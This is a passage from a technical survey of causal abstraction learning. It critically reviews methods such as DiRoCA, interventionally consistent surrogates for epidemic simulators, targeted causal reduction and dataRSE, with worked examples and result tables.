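The added noise resembles measurement error more than a new environment. In a new environment, a change in the noise in smoking would also change cancer, and do(Smoking = 1) would still hold smoking at 1. The researchers describe the results as a function of an "outlier fraction" α, but their formula adds α times the noise to every record, so every record is contaminated unless α is zero.

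In the empirical tests, this kind of noise favors small coefficients whether or not they are correct. The nonlinear version of LUCAS shows how much this could matter:

| Test data | Zero radii | DiRoCA, radii 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same noise samples as in training | 2.42 | 13.48 |
| New noise samples | 16.39 | 8.98 |
| New noise samples plus added noise | 877 | 122 |

The researchers conclude that the ordinary learner overfits the training noise. Overfitting may be part of the explanation, but small coefficients also give lower error when the rows are unrelated, as in the example with t² + 1. If the errors are averages over samples and variables, the noise added to the high-level records contributes 100 to the error. That leaves about 13 for the noise that passes through DiRoCA's map, and the squares of the map's 18 coefficients would add up to about 0.4, compared with about 23 for the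 ordinary learner. A map with such small coefficients may be stable mainly because its output depends little on the low-level data.

### Wrong mechanisms and wrong intervention maps

The researchers also tested the maps on data from models with sine functions in place of linear mechanisms, and with an omega that matched some interventions incorrectly. These are the squared errors of the empirical version:

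| Test | Zero radii | DiRoCA, radii from the bound | DiRoCA, best radii |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain, sine mechanisms | 138.3 | 191.7 | 135.3 |
| Linear LUCAS, sine mechanisms | 338.7 | 500.1 | 327.4 |
| Chain, wrong omega | 50.4 | 105.0 | 39.2 |
| Linear LUCAS, wrong omega | 305.5 | 459.1 | 304.1 |
| Nonlinear LUCAS, wrong omega | 18.7 | 18.2 | 9.1 |

With its best radii, DiRoCA always outperforms the other methods, but those radii are chosen for each setting by test error, which brings back the optimiser's curse. On linear LUCAS with a wrong omega, its advantage of 1.4 is also much smaller than the spread of 7.8 in its results.

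The omega test also can't show much about protection, because the wrong omega slightly lowered the errors of the unprotected learner, the one with zero radii. With the correct omega, those errors were 57.0 on the chain and 309.8 on linear LUCAS. The "correct" omega for LUCAS is itself strange, because the published list translates a low-level intervention that causes lung cancer in non-smokers into a high-level one that prevents it.

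In the Gaussian version, the results were mixed. On the chain with sine mechanisms, the radii from the bound gave the lowest error, 0.40, compared with 2.96 for zero radii. With a wrong omega, zero radii gave the lowest error, 0.71, compared with 1.43 for the best DiRoCA setting.

### Batteries and colored digits

On the battery data without added noise, the Abs-LiNGAM regression had the lowest error, 59, compared with 84 for DiRoCA with radii from the bound and 94 with zero radii. With noise, Abs-LiNGAM's error rose to 3,035, while DiRoCA's was 297 ± 168 with radii from the bound and 320 ± 148 with zero radii. The two DiRoCA results are too close, given their spread, for us to conclude much about robustness. Abs-LiNGAM was at a disadvantage because the battery data contain no paired samples.

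The largest test maps images of colored handwritten digits, each made up of 3,072 numbers, to a code of 64 numbers from an existing neural network. The researchers protected only the image level and then added pixel noise or rotated the images. The relative errors, in per cent, were:

| Method | Clean | Pixel noise | Rotated 30° | Rotated 90° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero radii | 88 | 22,207 | 1,777 | 3,596 |
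| Abs-LiNGAM, version for noisy records | 228 | 471 | 277 | 288 |
| DiRoCA, radius from the bound (61.69) | 70 | 215 | 102 | 106 |
| DiRoCA, radius 20 | 20 | 48 | 28 | 31 |

Here robustness helped even on clean images, as one would expect from a penalty on large coefficients when a linear map has 3,072 inputs. The radius again had a large effect. Radii of 8 and 40 gave clean errors of 36 and 39, about twice the error at 20.

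The rotation results are easier to achieve than they look. Before measuring error, the evaluation shifts every method's predictions so that their average matches the average of the true codes, which a user wouldn't know. After this shift, a map whose coefficients are all zero would predict the average code for every image, and rotation couldn't affect it. The paper doesn't report this map's error, so it is unclear how much of DiRoCA's stability comes from recognising the digits.

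## Learned surrogates for complex simulators

The methods described so far learn from a fixed collection of samples, such as one person's brain scan or three hours of battery measurements. A simulator removes this limit, because its user can run it under any intervention and record every variable. But an agent-based model, which simulates each person, household or firm separately, can be too slow for testing hundreds of policies.

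The usual remedy is a surrogate, a model that is fitted to the simulator's output and takes less computation to run. The simulator is the low-level model and the surrogate is the high-level one. A surrogate can reproduce ordinary runs well and still mispredict the effects of policies. For example, if the infection rate stays constant throughout every ordinary run of an epidemic model, a surrogate that continues the trend of the first week could fit those runs, but it would predict that a lockdown in the second week has no effect.

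In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2024) treat this as an abstraction problem. They assume that experts can specify tau, because policymakers usually know which totals they care about. In a model of forced migration, for example, tau could count the displaced people at each location. The learner must find the surrogate and omega.

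### An epidemic on a grid

Their main test uses a grid in which every cell is a person who is susceptible, infected or recovered. At each time step,

- a susceptible person with k infected neighbours, out of four, becomes infected with probability 1 − (1 − α)^k;
- an infected person recovers with probability β;
- a recovered person becomes susceptible again with probability γ.

Every intervention sets α, β, γ and the initial share of infected people. Some also set α to zero during a five-step lockdown that starts between steps 5 and 10. Tau counts the people in each of the three groups at every step.

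The researchers tried three kinds of surrogate. The first uses the classical epidemic equations, which treat the population as perfectly mixed. The second is a recurrent network, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. The third is a hybrid, in which a recurrent network corrects the output of the equations. All three produce probabilities for the three groups and draw the counts from those probabilities.

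Omega is needed because the same α gives different infection probabilities at the two levels. Suppose α is 0.2 and a tenth of the population, scattered at random, is infected. On the grid, a susceptible person becomes infected in the next step with probability 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 0.078. In the equations, α times the infected share gives a probability of 0.02, so α would have to be about 0.78 to match the grid. Dyer and colleagues therefore use a neural network to translate α, β and γ. Omega leaves the initial share of infected people and the timing of the lockdown unchanged.

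The translated α can't exceed 1, but in this example a grid value of 0.3 would need to translate to about 1.15, so the equations can't match some epidemics even in the first step. The other two surrogates can correct for this, but then omega no longer has a definite meaning. For example, if omega doubled α and the recurrent network halved it again, the predictions would stay the same.

### Why the loss reduces to maximum likelihood

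Let η be a probability distribution over interventions, which can give more weight to the policies that matter most. The loss is

```
L = average over i from η of  KL( tau(P_i), Q_i )
```

where P_i is the simulator's distribution under intervention i, and Q_i is the surrogate's distribution under omega(i). If p_i(y) and q_i(y) are the probabilities of an aggregate outcome y under tau(P_i) and Q_i, then

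```
KL( tau(P_i), Q_i ) = average over y from tau(P_i) of  [ ln p_i(y) − ln q_i(y) ]
```

Nobody can compute p_i(y) for a complex simulator, because that would mean adding up all the ways the agents could produce the same totals. But the first term depends only on the simulator and tau, which are fixed, so changing omega or the surrogate affects only the second term, the average of −ln q_i(y). Minimising this average means making the simulated outcomes as probable as possible under the surrogate, which is maximum likelihood.

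The algorithm draws an intervention from η, runs the simulator once, applies tau and stores the result. It repeats this 1,000 times, then fits omega and the surrogate together by gradient descent. One run per intervention is enough because the loss averages over interventions as well as outcomes.

This is close to fitting a surrogate by maximum likelihood with the intervention as an input. The abstraction framework mainly adds a reason to choose an η that covers the policies of interest.

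Dropping the first term also makes the remaining term harder to interpret. Its lowest achievable value is unknown, so a high value could come from the surrogate's errors or from randomness in the simulator. This weakens the guarantee that Dyer and colleagues prove. For a simulator with finitely many states, the probability that a policy drawn from η has a divergence of at least ε is at most the average negative log-likelihood divided by ε. Their best epidemic surrogate has an average of about 1,990 nats. The bound therefore reaches 5% only when ε is about 39,800 nats, so it rules out very little.

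### Training with and without lockdowns

Dyer and colleagues trained each surrogate once on a mixture of runs with and without lockdowns, and once on runs without any. They repeated this five times. The median negative log-likelihoods on new runs, where lower is better, were:

| Surrogate | Mixed test runs, trained with lockdowns | Mixed test runs, trained without | Runs without lockdowns, trained with lockdowns | Runs without lockdowns, trained without |
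| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equations | 4,010 | 10,000 | 7,630 | 2,150 |
| Recurrent network | 2,090 | 21,800 | 2,220 | 1,640 |
| Hybrid | 1,990 | 8,400 | 1,860 | 1,430 |

On the mixed runs, training with lockdowns also reduced the squared error of the predicted counts, by a factor of about 14 for the recurrent network, 5.5 for the hybrid and 2.7 for the equations. (Only the ratios are usable, because some of the published errors exceed the maximum that the paper's own formula allows.)

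The mistakes would matter to a policymaker. In the simulator, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than no lockdown. The recurrent network trained without lockdowns never ranked "no lockdown" worst, and it ranked it best in one of the five repeats. The hybrid trained without lockdowns predicted in one example that a lockdown at step 7 would temporarily increase infections. Training with lockdowns removed most of these errors, although the equations still failed to rank "no lockdown" last in two of five repeats.

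The researchers call the two training schemes interventional and observational. An earlier version of the paper, *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023), acknowledges in a footnote that these names are misleading, since both schemes intervene on the parameters. The schemes differ in whether the training set includes the kind of policy being tested. The experiment shows that the lockdown runs are necessary, but it doesn't compare the method with a conventional surrogate trained on the same runs.

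Adding lockdowns to the training set also made predictions for ordinary runs worse. Dyer and colleagues call the drop minor and attribute it to overfitting, because the surrogates trained without lockdowns had specialised in ordinary runs. That is plausible for the hybrid, but the negative log-likelihood of the equations more than tripled. The equations are too rigid to match both kinds of run with one omega, so the fit is a compromise between them. When no surrogate in the family can match every intervention, η determines which interventions the learned surrogate gets wrong.

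In a second test, the low-level model simulates grass, sheep and wolves, and the policy is to introduce bears at a chosen time. Training on this policy again helped, but the recurrent network did better than the hybrid on the policy tests (780 against 930). The hybrid's advantage in the epidemic test may therefore not carry over to other simulators.

The surrogates ran only about three times as fast as the simulators. After 1,000 simulator runs for training, a user would need more than 1,500 surrogate runs to save any time, not counting the roughly 20 minutes needed to train each surrogate. The savings could be much larger for a slower simulator, but these experiments didn't include one.

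### Finding the causes of a given target

Sometimes the user knows which outcome needs explaining but not which totals matter. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) addresses this case with targeted causal reduction, a method that learns the high-level causes of one target quantity specified by the user. For example, if outside forces push a set of masses connected by springs, the final speed of their centre of mass depends on the total force at each moment, not on which mass receives it, so one well-chosen variable can summarise many separate pushes.

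The method uses shift interventions, which add a constant to a variable's function instead of replacing the function. If an experimenter sets X_2 to 5, any simultaneous intervention on the causes of X_2 has no effect through X_2. Adding 5 to X_2 preserves the influence of its causes, so a single run can apply small random shifts to every variable.

Let x be the low-level state and i the vector of shifts. Each learned cause has two sets of weights, one for tau and one for omega:

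```
Z_k = t_k'x                             (value of the cause)
shift of Z_k = w_k'i                    (effect of the intervention on the cause)
Y = α_1 Z_1 + ... + α_n Z_n + β + noise
```

The learner finds t, w, α, β and the noise variances. Omega never shifts Y directly, so the causes have to account for every change in the target.

The loss is again an average KL divergence over sampled interventions, now between joint distributions of Y and the causes. Because tau is learned, the first term in the divergence is no longer constant. Without this term, shrinking Z would improve the likelihood, since squeezing a variable into a narrower range raises its density. The full divergence doesn't change when Z is rescaled. The given target also prevents the complete collapse that can occur when the high-level model is learned, because a constant Z could not account for the shifts in Y.

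Kekić and colleagues compute the loss by treating the distributions as Gaussian and using only their means and covariances. The exact divergence is the sum of one term for the distribution of the causes and one for the distribution of Y given the causes. It is also an upper bound on the divergence for Y alone, so a small value means that the high-level model predicts Y well on average over the sampled shifts.

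### The solution for one cause

If the simulator is a linear model, there is a formula for the best single cause. Divide its variables into those that define the target and the candidate causes. Let W_cc contain the weights among the candidates, W_cy those from the candidates to the target's variables, and W_yy those among the target's variables. If the target is a weighted sum with coefficients t_Y, then, up to scale,

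```
t = W_cy (I − W_yy)⁻¹ t_Y
w = (I − W_cc)⁻¹ t
```

(The published formula for t has W_yy in place of W_cy, but the proof and the paper's example require W_cy.)

The first line is the weight condition for linear abstractions, W_ij s_j = m_ij t_i. Massidda and colleagues used it to check whether two high-level variables are compatible. Here the effect is already fixed, so the learner can choose a cause that satisfies the condition.

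For a chain X_1 → X_2 → X_3 → Y with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 2, the formula gives t = (0, 0, 2) and w = (0.5, 1, 2). Tau depends only on X_3, because X_1 and X_2 affect Y only through it. Omega gives every variable a nonzero weight, because a shift in any of them changes Y. For example, a shift of 1 in X_1 raises X_3 by 0.25 and Y by 0.5.

Kekić and colleagues prove that this is the only linear one-cause solution with zero loss, apart from its scale, under these conditions:

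- The low-level model is linear with independent Gaussian noise.
- The target's variables have no effect on the candidate causes.
- The interventions shift every candidate cause.
- The shifts either vary continuously around zero or include "do nothing" and as many linearly independent shifts as there are candidates.

The candidate causes may form loops. The last condition makes sense because each independent shift changes the average of Y, which gives one equation for w. With three candidates, three equations determine w up to scale, and w then determines t.

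The third condition is easy to overlook. If nobody shifts X_3 in the chain, the learner has no basis to choose between Z = X_3 and Z = X_2, however much data it has from shifts to X_1 and X_2, because both choices explain the effects of all those shifts perfectly.

### Several causes

The theorem extends to several causes that don't affect each other. If effects along different paths don't cancel, the solution with the most causes is unique apart from the order and scale of the causes. This solution splits the one-cause solution into separate groups of variables.

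The algorithm isn't given these groups in advance, so it uses a penalty to discourage overlap. For each pair of causes, it takes the absolute values of their weights, scales each set to unit length and computes the dot product. The result is 0 if the causes share no variables and 1 if their weights are proportional. For weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), it is 0.5. The penalty adds up these results over all pairs for both tau and omega.

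This penalty alone would allow one cause to take all the weight, so the method also uses a balancing term. With two causes, each of its two parts is 1 if a single cause has all the weight and about 0.71 if the weights are equally large. The two penalties don't guarantee separate groups, and the balancing term favors equal strengths even if the true strengths differ.

In tests on random linear models, the learned weights converged to the formula's solution. When the low-level model had two separate chains leading to the target, the method assigned one cause to each chain. Kekić and colleagues then tested the method on two physical simulations.

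The first simulation was of a ball that starts in one of two valleys and sometimes rolls over the hump between them. The target was the ball's final position, and the interventions were small changes to its velocity at every step. The method gave most weight to the period when the ball either crosses the hump or fails to, which is when a push makes a difference, even though the final position is easiest to predict from the position just before the end. The second simulation had four unequal masses connected by springs. The target was the speed of their centre of mass in a diagonal direction. The method identified horizontal and vertical motion as two independent causes, with omega weights proportional to the masses.

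The physical tests are encouraging because their results agree with known physics, but the tests are small. Kekić and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs many simulator runs and that linear maps may be too limited for some simulations. Dyer and colleagues consider the method impractical for large-scale models.

### Explaining trained policies

*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) replaces the linear maps with nonlinear ones. In reinforcement learning, a program uses trial and error to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that earn a high total reward. The researchers add a small random shift to every action of a trained policy. The low-level variables are the states and actions at every time step, and the target is the total reward.

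Tau and omega are now sums of separate functions, one for each variable and time step. Each function is a weighted sum of bell curves centred on different values, so a heat map of the weights shows which values raise the reward at which times. The high-level model stays linear and Gaussian.

Nonlinear maps can match the means and variances even when the cause has an oddly shaped distribution, such as one with two peaks. To discourage this, the researchers rescale the cause under each intervention to mean 0 and variance 1, and penalise the Wasserstein distance between its distribution and a standard normal.

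They also prove a uniqueness theorem, which assumes additive noise, a non-zero effect of the cause on the target, and an exact match for every possible shift of every candidate variable. The match fixes the average of tau over the noise for each shift, which amounts to a blurred version of tau. If the Fourier transform of the noise density is never zero, as with Gaussian noise, the blurred version determines tau up to scale and an added constant.

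The method found the exact solution for ten synthetic models that have one. Each model had only ten variables, but the method used ten million interventions per model with 1,024 samples each, or about ten billion samples per model.

They then applied the method to two tasks. In the first, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright. The method showed that one policy did better swinging clockwise than counterclockwise, although the task is symmetric, and comparing rewards from the two starting sides confirmed this. According to omega, more negative torque near the end would help a second policy, which often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction after reaching the top.

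In the other task, a simulated robot arm played table tennis. The arm tended to earn high rewards when it drew back before the ball arrived and swung forward as the ball reached it, and low rewards when it swung too early. Balls that landed near the net or drifted toward the outer edge of the table were harder to return. The positions of 400 missed balls fit this pattern.

The uniqueness theorem doesn't cover these two explanations, because the experiments shift only the actions, not the states. The chain example had the same gap because X_3 was not shifted. Some of the findings also don't come from the interventions. Changing the robot's actions doesn't affect the ball before the robot touches it, so the weights on the ball's incoming path reflect differences between episodes. The independent checks are therefore better evidence for the explanations than the theorem is.

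### Interventions outside the sample

The three methods differ in what they take as given:

| Method | Tau | Omega | High-level model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interventionally consistent surrogates | Given | Learned, nonlinear | Learned within a chosen family |
| Targeted causal reduction | Given for the target, learned for the causes, linear | Learned, linear | Coefficients learned, graph given |
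| Nonlinear extension | Given for the target, learned for the causes, nonlinear | Learned, nonlinear | Coefficients learned, graph given |

All three minimise an average over sampled interventions, so even a loss of zero guarantees consistency only for the kinds of intervention in the sample. Every lockdown in the epidemic tests lasts five steps, starts between steps 5 and 10 and stops all infection, as in training. The low test errors therefore don't show how well the surrogates would predict the effects of a lockdown that starts at step 20 or only halves α. If α fell, the equations would at least predict fewer new infections in the next step, but a recurrent network might not.

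A few shifts can determine a linear map everywhere, but only if the system is linear. Suppose that a shift of i raises Y by i when i is between −1 and 1, and that larger shifts raise it by only 1. A linear reduction trained on shifts between −1 and 1 would fit perfectly but wrongly predict a rise of 3 for a shift of 3. The pendulum and table-tennis experiments have a similar limit. The researchers set the shift size at the point beyond which the reward would start to fall substantially, so the explanations describe the policies near their usual behaviour.

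For nonlinear maps, Kekić and colleagues conjecture that if the sampled shifts leave out some region and one reduction has zero loss, then infinitely many others do too, so the sample would not determine tau. In their argument, they change tau by an amount that averages to zero over the noise for every sampled shift but not for the missing ones. This keeps the means correct, but they have not yet shown how to keep the variances correct at the same time. They report that the normality penalty helps when the sampled shifts cover too narrow a range.

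The danger is greatest when someone uses a surrogate to search for the best policy. The optimiser's curse applies to this search too, and the search may move outside the training sample. With a simulator, the user can at least check the surrogate's prediction by running the slow model a few times under the chosen policy.

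## Learning the map when the high-level model is incomplete or unknown

Targeted causal reduction needs only one high-level variable, but the user must fix the shape of the high-level graph and run a simulator under many interventions. Other methods may use less information, such as low-level observations and a list of high-level variables, just a treatment and an outcome, or no high-level information at all. The less of the high-level model is known, the more maps pass the consistency test, so each method needs a further assumption to choose among them.

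### Known groupings, unknown mechanisms

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, assume they are given an almost complete map, which specifies which low-level variables form each high-level variable and which of their values count as the same. In a nutrition study, for example, carbohydrates, fat and protein could form one variable, with two dishes sharing a value if they contain the same number of calories. Applying this map to low-level samples produces the missing high-level data, but the learner still has to find the high-level mechanisms.

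Observational data alone can't determine these mechanisms. In one of their examples, a cancer drug comes in two doses, and it helps only wealthy patients, who have better nutrition and medical care. Taking both doses gives a wealthy patient a 90% chance of recovery, and everyone else has a 10% chance. Half of all patients are wealthy, but wealthy patients make up 94% of those who take both doses. So about 85% of the people who take both doses recover, but only 50% would if everyone had to take them.

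Suppose the high-level model keeps only Treatment (both doses or not) and Recovery. One such model fits the observational data perfectly but predicts a recovery rate of 0.85 under do(Treatment = 1). Another fits equally well and predicts the correct rate, 0.50. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, without further assumptions, a high-level model that matches the observational distribution will almost never match the interventional ones.

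They also assume a causal diagram over the groups, which also marks pairs of groups that have a hidden common cause. An expert can draw this far more easily than a diagram over every pixel of an image. The learner then trains a neural causal model, in which a separate neural network computes each high-level variable from its direct causes and random noise. Variables with a hidden common cause share a noise term.

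The diagram and the data determine the effect of an intervention only if every model that fits both implies the same effect. If the diagram for the drug study leaves out wealth, it must show a hidden common cause of Treatment and Recovery, and 0.85 and 0.50 are both still possible. If the diagram includes wealth, the learner can average the recovery rates of the two wealth groups, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

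In another version of their method, Xia and Bareinboim learn which values to merge by training a simpler representation of each group of variables. They report that their experiments support the theory, and use image data to illustrate how the method scales.

### Groupings that merge different effects

The method assumes that merged values have the same effects on the other high-level variables, which Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition. In their yes/no version of the cholesterol example, the probability of heart disease is 0.9 for people with high LDL and low HDL, and 0.1 for everyone else. Total cholesterol (LDL + HDL) violates the condition because it merges the 0.9 group with one of the 0.1 groups. The difference LDL − HDL merges only groups with a probability of 0.1, so it satisfies the condition and is a valid high-level variable.

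A learned representation usually discards some information, and without the true low-level model nobody can check whether that information mattered. Xia and Bareinboim therefore dropped the condition in their 2025 follow-up, *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. Their main example has two insurance companies and three plans:

| Plan | Price | Share at company 1 | Share at company 2 | Probability that a claim succeeds |
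| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cheap | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Cheap | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Expensive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the high-level model records only the price, do(Plan = cheap) could mean plan 1 or plan 2, which have very different effects. The 2025 paper treats this intervention as a mixture of the two plans, in the proportions already found among each company's customers. At company 1, four in five customers with a cheap plan have plan 1, so the success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company 2, only one in five has plan 1, so the rate is 0.26.

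This grouping also changes the causal diagram. At the low level, the company affects a claim only through the plan. When the high-level model includes only the plan's price, the company affects the claim even if an intervention fixes the price, so the high-level diagram needs a new arrow from company to claim. A model trained without that arrow would have to predict the same success rate at both companies for a given price.

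*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* gives rules for adding such links. Suppose a variable X merges values with different effects on Y:

- Every direct cause of X gets an arrow to Y.
- If X shares a hidden common cause with another variable, Y now shares one with that variable and with X.
- If X has other effects besides Y, each of them now shares a hidden common cause with Y, because the lost detail about X influences both.

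Xia and Bareinboim prove that the resulting diagram captures exactly the constraints that hold among the high-level variables. However, its additional hidden common causes can make it impossible to calculate an effect from observational data.

The mixture also makes the high-level model depend on current behaviour. If company 1 stopped selling plan 2, its success rate under do(Plan = cheap) would rise from 0.74 to 0.9, even though plan 1 would work as before.

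### Common causes missing from the high-level model

In the drug study, someone had to know that wealth belonged in the high-level model. An expert who defines only a treatment and an outcome can easily miss a common cause. Massidda and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for linear models and look for the missing variables.

Their smallest example has three low-level variables. X_1 affects both X_2 and X_3, and the high-level model keeps only the treatment Y_T = X_2 and the outcome Y_O = X_3. To see the effect on the numbers, suppose that

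```
X_1 = E_1
X_2 = X_1 + E_2
X_3 = X_2 + 2 X_1 + E_3
```

where the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Raising the treatment by one unit raises the outcome by 1. But regressing Y_O on Y_T gives a slope of 2, because the treatment tends to be high when X_1 is high, and X_1 also raises the outcome directly. At the low level, including X_1 in the regression corrects the slope. The high-level model has no X_1 to include.

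In the high-level model, the noise of the treatment is E_1 + E_2 and the noise of the outcome is 2E_1 + E_3, so both contain E_1, because X_1 belongs to both variables' blocks. Massidda and colleagues prove that, barring exact cancellations, a high-level model is free of hidden common causes exactly when its blocks don't overlap. (They assume that the low-level model has none either.)

### Minimal sufficient extensions

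The simplest repair is to turn every dropped variable in an overlap into a high-level variable of its own, but then the high-level model could become almost as large as the low-level one. Massidda and colleagues look instead for minimal sufficient extensions. Such an extension

- keeps the expert's groups unchanged and adds new ones;
- satisfies the graphical conditions for a linear abstraction and has no overlapping blocks;
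- would have overlapping blocks again if any of the new groups were missing.

Suppose X_1 affects X_2 and X_3, which each affect both the treatment X_4 and the outcome X_5. One minimal extension adds a single variable made from X_2 and X_3. Another adds X_1, X_2 and X_3 as separate variables. Both are minimal because every variable they add is needed.

The Relevant Sufficiency Extender (RSE) finds all minimal extensions from the low-level graph and the expert's groups:

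1. Check the graphical conditions. If they fail, abandon this branch, because adding groups can never repair it.
2. Compute the blocks and look for sets of high-level variables whose blocks overlap. If there are none, return the current groups as a solution.
3. Take the smallest such set. Among the low-level variables that all its blocks share, find those with an arrow to a variable that belongs to only one block. Every minimal extension must include them.
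4. Try every way of dividing these variables into groups, and start again with each.

In the example, step 3 selects X_2 and X_3 but not X_1, whose arrows lead only to other shared variables. If step 4 puts X_2 and X_3 together, the search is finished. If it separates them, X_1 becomes a common cause of two new variables, and the next round has to add it.

Sometimes no extension exists. Suppose an expert has grouped X_2 with X_3. Of the two, only X_3 affects X_4, which is a common cause of two other high-level variables. Adding X_4 would break the rule that either all members of a group have a direct path to another group or none do. The expert would have to revise the original groups.

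More often there are too many extensions. There are 115,975 ways to group ten variables. In simulations with five missing common causes, a faster version of RSE often reached its limit of 10,000 solutions.

### Choosing an extension from data

The graph does not show how strong the effects are, and many of the extensions it allows have no consistent high-level model. The second algorithm, dataRSE, uses low-level observations to choose among the allowed extensions. It also needs the map's coefficients for the variables the expert has defined.

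Massidda and colleagues give an example in which three variables affect both the treatment and the outcome, and the treatment raises the outcome by 1 per unit:

| Variable | Direct effect on treatment | Direct effect on outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X_1 | 1 | 2 |
| X_2 | 1 | 1 |
| X_3 | 2 | 2 |

All five ways of grouping X_1, X_2 and X_3 are minimal sufficient extensions. The algorithm chooses one as follows:

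1. **Regress.** Regress the treatment on X_1, X_2 and X_3, and the outcome on the same variables plus the treatment. With unlimited data, the coefficients of X_1, X_2 and X_3 are the numbers in the table.
2. **Cluster.** Group variables whose rows are proportional. X_2 and X_3 belong together because (2, 2) is twice (1, 1). X_1 stays separate.
3. **Factor.** The rows of X_2 and X_3 form a matrix of rank one, meaning that it is the product of a single column and a single row. Here these are the column (1, 2) and the row (1, 1). The column gives the map, Y = X_2 + 2X_3, and the row gives the effects of Y on the treatment and the outcome. The scale and sign of Y are arbitrary, because doubling the column and halving the row leaves the product unchanged.
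4. **Recurse.** Keep the new variables that affect only the treatment, the outcome or other variables with overlapping blocks, and start again if any overlap remains.

The rows must be proportional for the same reason that total cholesterol fails. Raising X_1 by one unit has twice as much direct effect on the outcome as on the treatment, while for X_2 the two effects are equal, so no single variable can represent both X_1 and X_2. Step 4 holds back the remaining new variables because the regressions measure effects on the treatment and the outcome only, and two groups could have proportional effects on these but different effects on another new variable.

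Keeping all three variables separate would also give a consistent model here. To exclude such needlessly fine-grained solutions, Massidda and colleagues use a non-collinearity condition: if a new variable affects only the confounded variables, its effects on them must not be proportional to those of any other new variable. They prove that at most one consistent minimal extension satisfies this condition throughout the recursion. If the regressions are exact, dataRSE recovers this extension and, up to scale, its map.

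With real samples, rows that should be proportional are only approximately so. The algorithm clusters them by angle and chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters. The rows of X_1 and X_2 are only 18 degrees apart, so the algorithm may need many samples to tell them apart.

Massidda and colleagues tested dataRSE on simulated systems with three to five missing common causes, giving it only the treatment, the outcome and the low-level graph and samples:

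| Samples | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | Average error in the treatment's effect of about 0.03 |
| 10,000 | Average error of 0.003; at most 0.3% of runs returned no solution |
| 20,000 | Correct groups in at least 93% of runs with up to three variables per group, and at least 80% with more |
| 50,000 | Correct groups in 99% of runs on average |

The error in the treatment's effect was small even when the groups were wrong, because most mistakes split one true variable into several, and a model with too many variables still adjusts for every common cause. The low-level graph and samples are enough to calculate this effect without the map. The benefit of dataRSE is a smaller model whose variables a person might be able to interpret.

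The simulations meet the method's assumptions by design. Each system has an exact linear abstraction, and Massidda and colleagues rejected systems that came close to violating the non-collinearity condition. When they allowed such systems, dataRSE needed more samples and sometimes merged variables that should have been separate. dataRSE also needs the correct low-level graph, which is rarely available outside neural networks, simulators and engineered systems.

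### No high-level variables at all

Efforts to find every high-level variable from low-level data go back to causal feature learning, which Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona developed in the 2010s. The method searches high-dimensional observations for large-scale causes and effects. In 2016, Chalupka and colleagues applied it to detailed climate data to discover El Niño without supervision.

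*Unsupervised Causal Abstraction* (Zhu, Mejia and colleagues, 2024) extends targeted causal reduction to cases with no specified target, using linear models and shift interventions. According to Massidda and colleagues, the method puts the low-level variables in causal order, divides them into consecutive groups, and assumes that the high-level graph has one cause and one effect.

Many solutions are consistent here, so consistency can't be used to choose between them. A chain of four variables, for example, can be divided into causes and effects in three places. For each division, any weighted sum of the later variables can be the target, and the formula for targeted causal reduction then gives a matching cause with zero loss. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which resembles principal component analysis, a method that summarises data by the combinations of variables with the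 most variance. They assume that a good summary preserves variation, and use this assumption in place of high-level data.

The resulting map depends on this choice as well as on the causal structure. Zhu and colleagues show that the preferred abstraction changes with the strengths of the low-level effects. A loss of this kind could also favor a quantity that varies widely over one, such as a patient's body temperature, that varies little but has large effects.

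### Effects that pass through a few factors

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar instead assume that low-level variables affect one another only through a small number of unobserved factors, as genes or neurons with similar functions might. These factors become the high-level variables.

For example, suppose the low-level graph has these arrows, where 1 means that the row variable affects the column variable:

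| | X_4 | X_5 | X_6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X_1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X_2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X_3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two factors can explain all seven arrows. Z_1 depends on X_1 and X_2 and affects X_4 and X_5, while Z_2 depends on X_2 and X_3 and affects X_5 and X_6. The table has low Boolean rank, meaning that a few such patterns combined with "or" reproduce it. The groups may overlap, as they do at X_2, so this is not a constructive abstraction.

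The state map tau computes each factor from the low-level variables that feed into it. The intervention map omega translates do(X_2 = c) into a change to the functions for Z_1 and Z_2, replacing X_2 with c in both. Z_1 still depends on X_1, and Z_2 on X_3. This gives a meaning to interventions on part of a group, such as forcing voter 3 to vote yes in Beckers and Halpern's election model. Saulus and colleagues prove that if the low-level system has this structure, the factor model is a uniform transformation of it.

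The factors also have to be recoverable from data. Saulus and colleagues build on a result by Lopez and colleagues (2022) that the low-level graph is identifiable if each factor has at least two inputs, there are no hidden common causes and the data reflect the graph faithfully. To get from the graph to the factors, they add an anchor assumption, which is that each factor has at least one input that feeds no other factor and at least one output that no other factor affects. In the example, X_1 and X_4 are anchors for Z_1, and X_3 and X_6 are anchors for Z_2.

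An input anchor's row shows exactly what its factor affects. Other rows combine the anchors' rows, as the row of X_2 combines those of X_1 and X_3. The anchors therefore determine the factors up to their order, even if nobody knows in advance which variables are anchors. Without X_1 and X_3, a single factor would explain the remaining arrows just as well as two.

Knowing which variables a factor connects doesn't determine its values. Replacing Z_1 with its cube would leave every low-level variable unchanged if the functions that generate X_4 and X_5 took the cube root first. If each factor is a linear function of its inputs, the theory determines its values up to a change of scale and an added constant.

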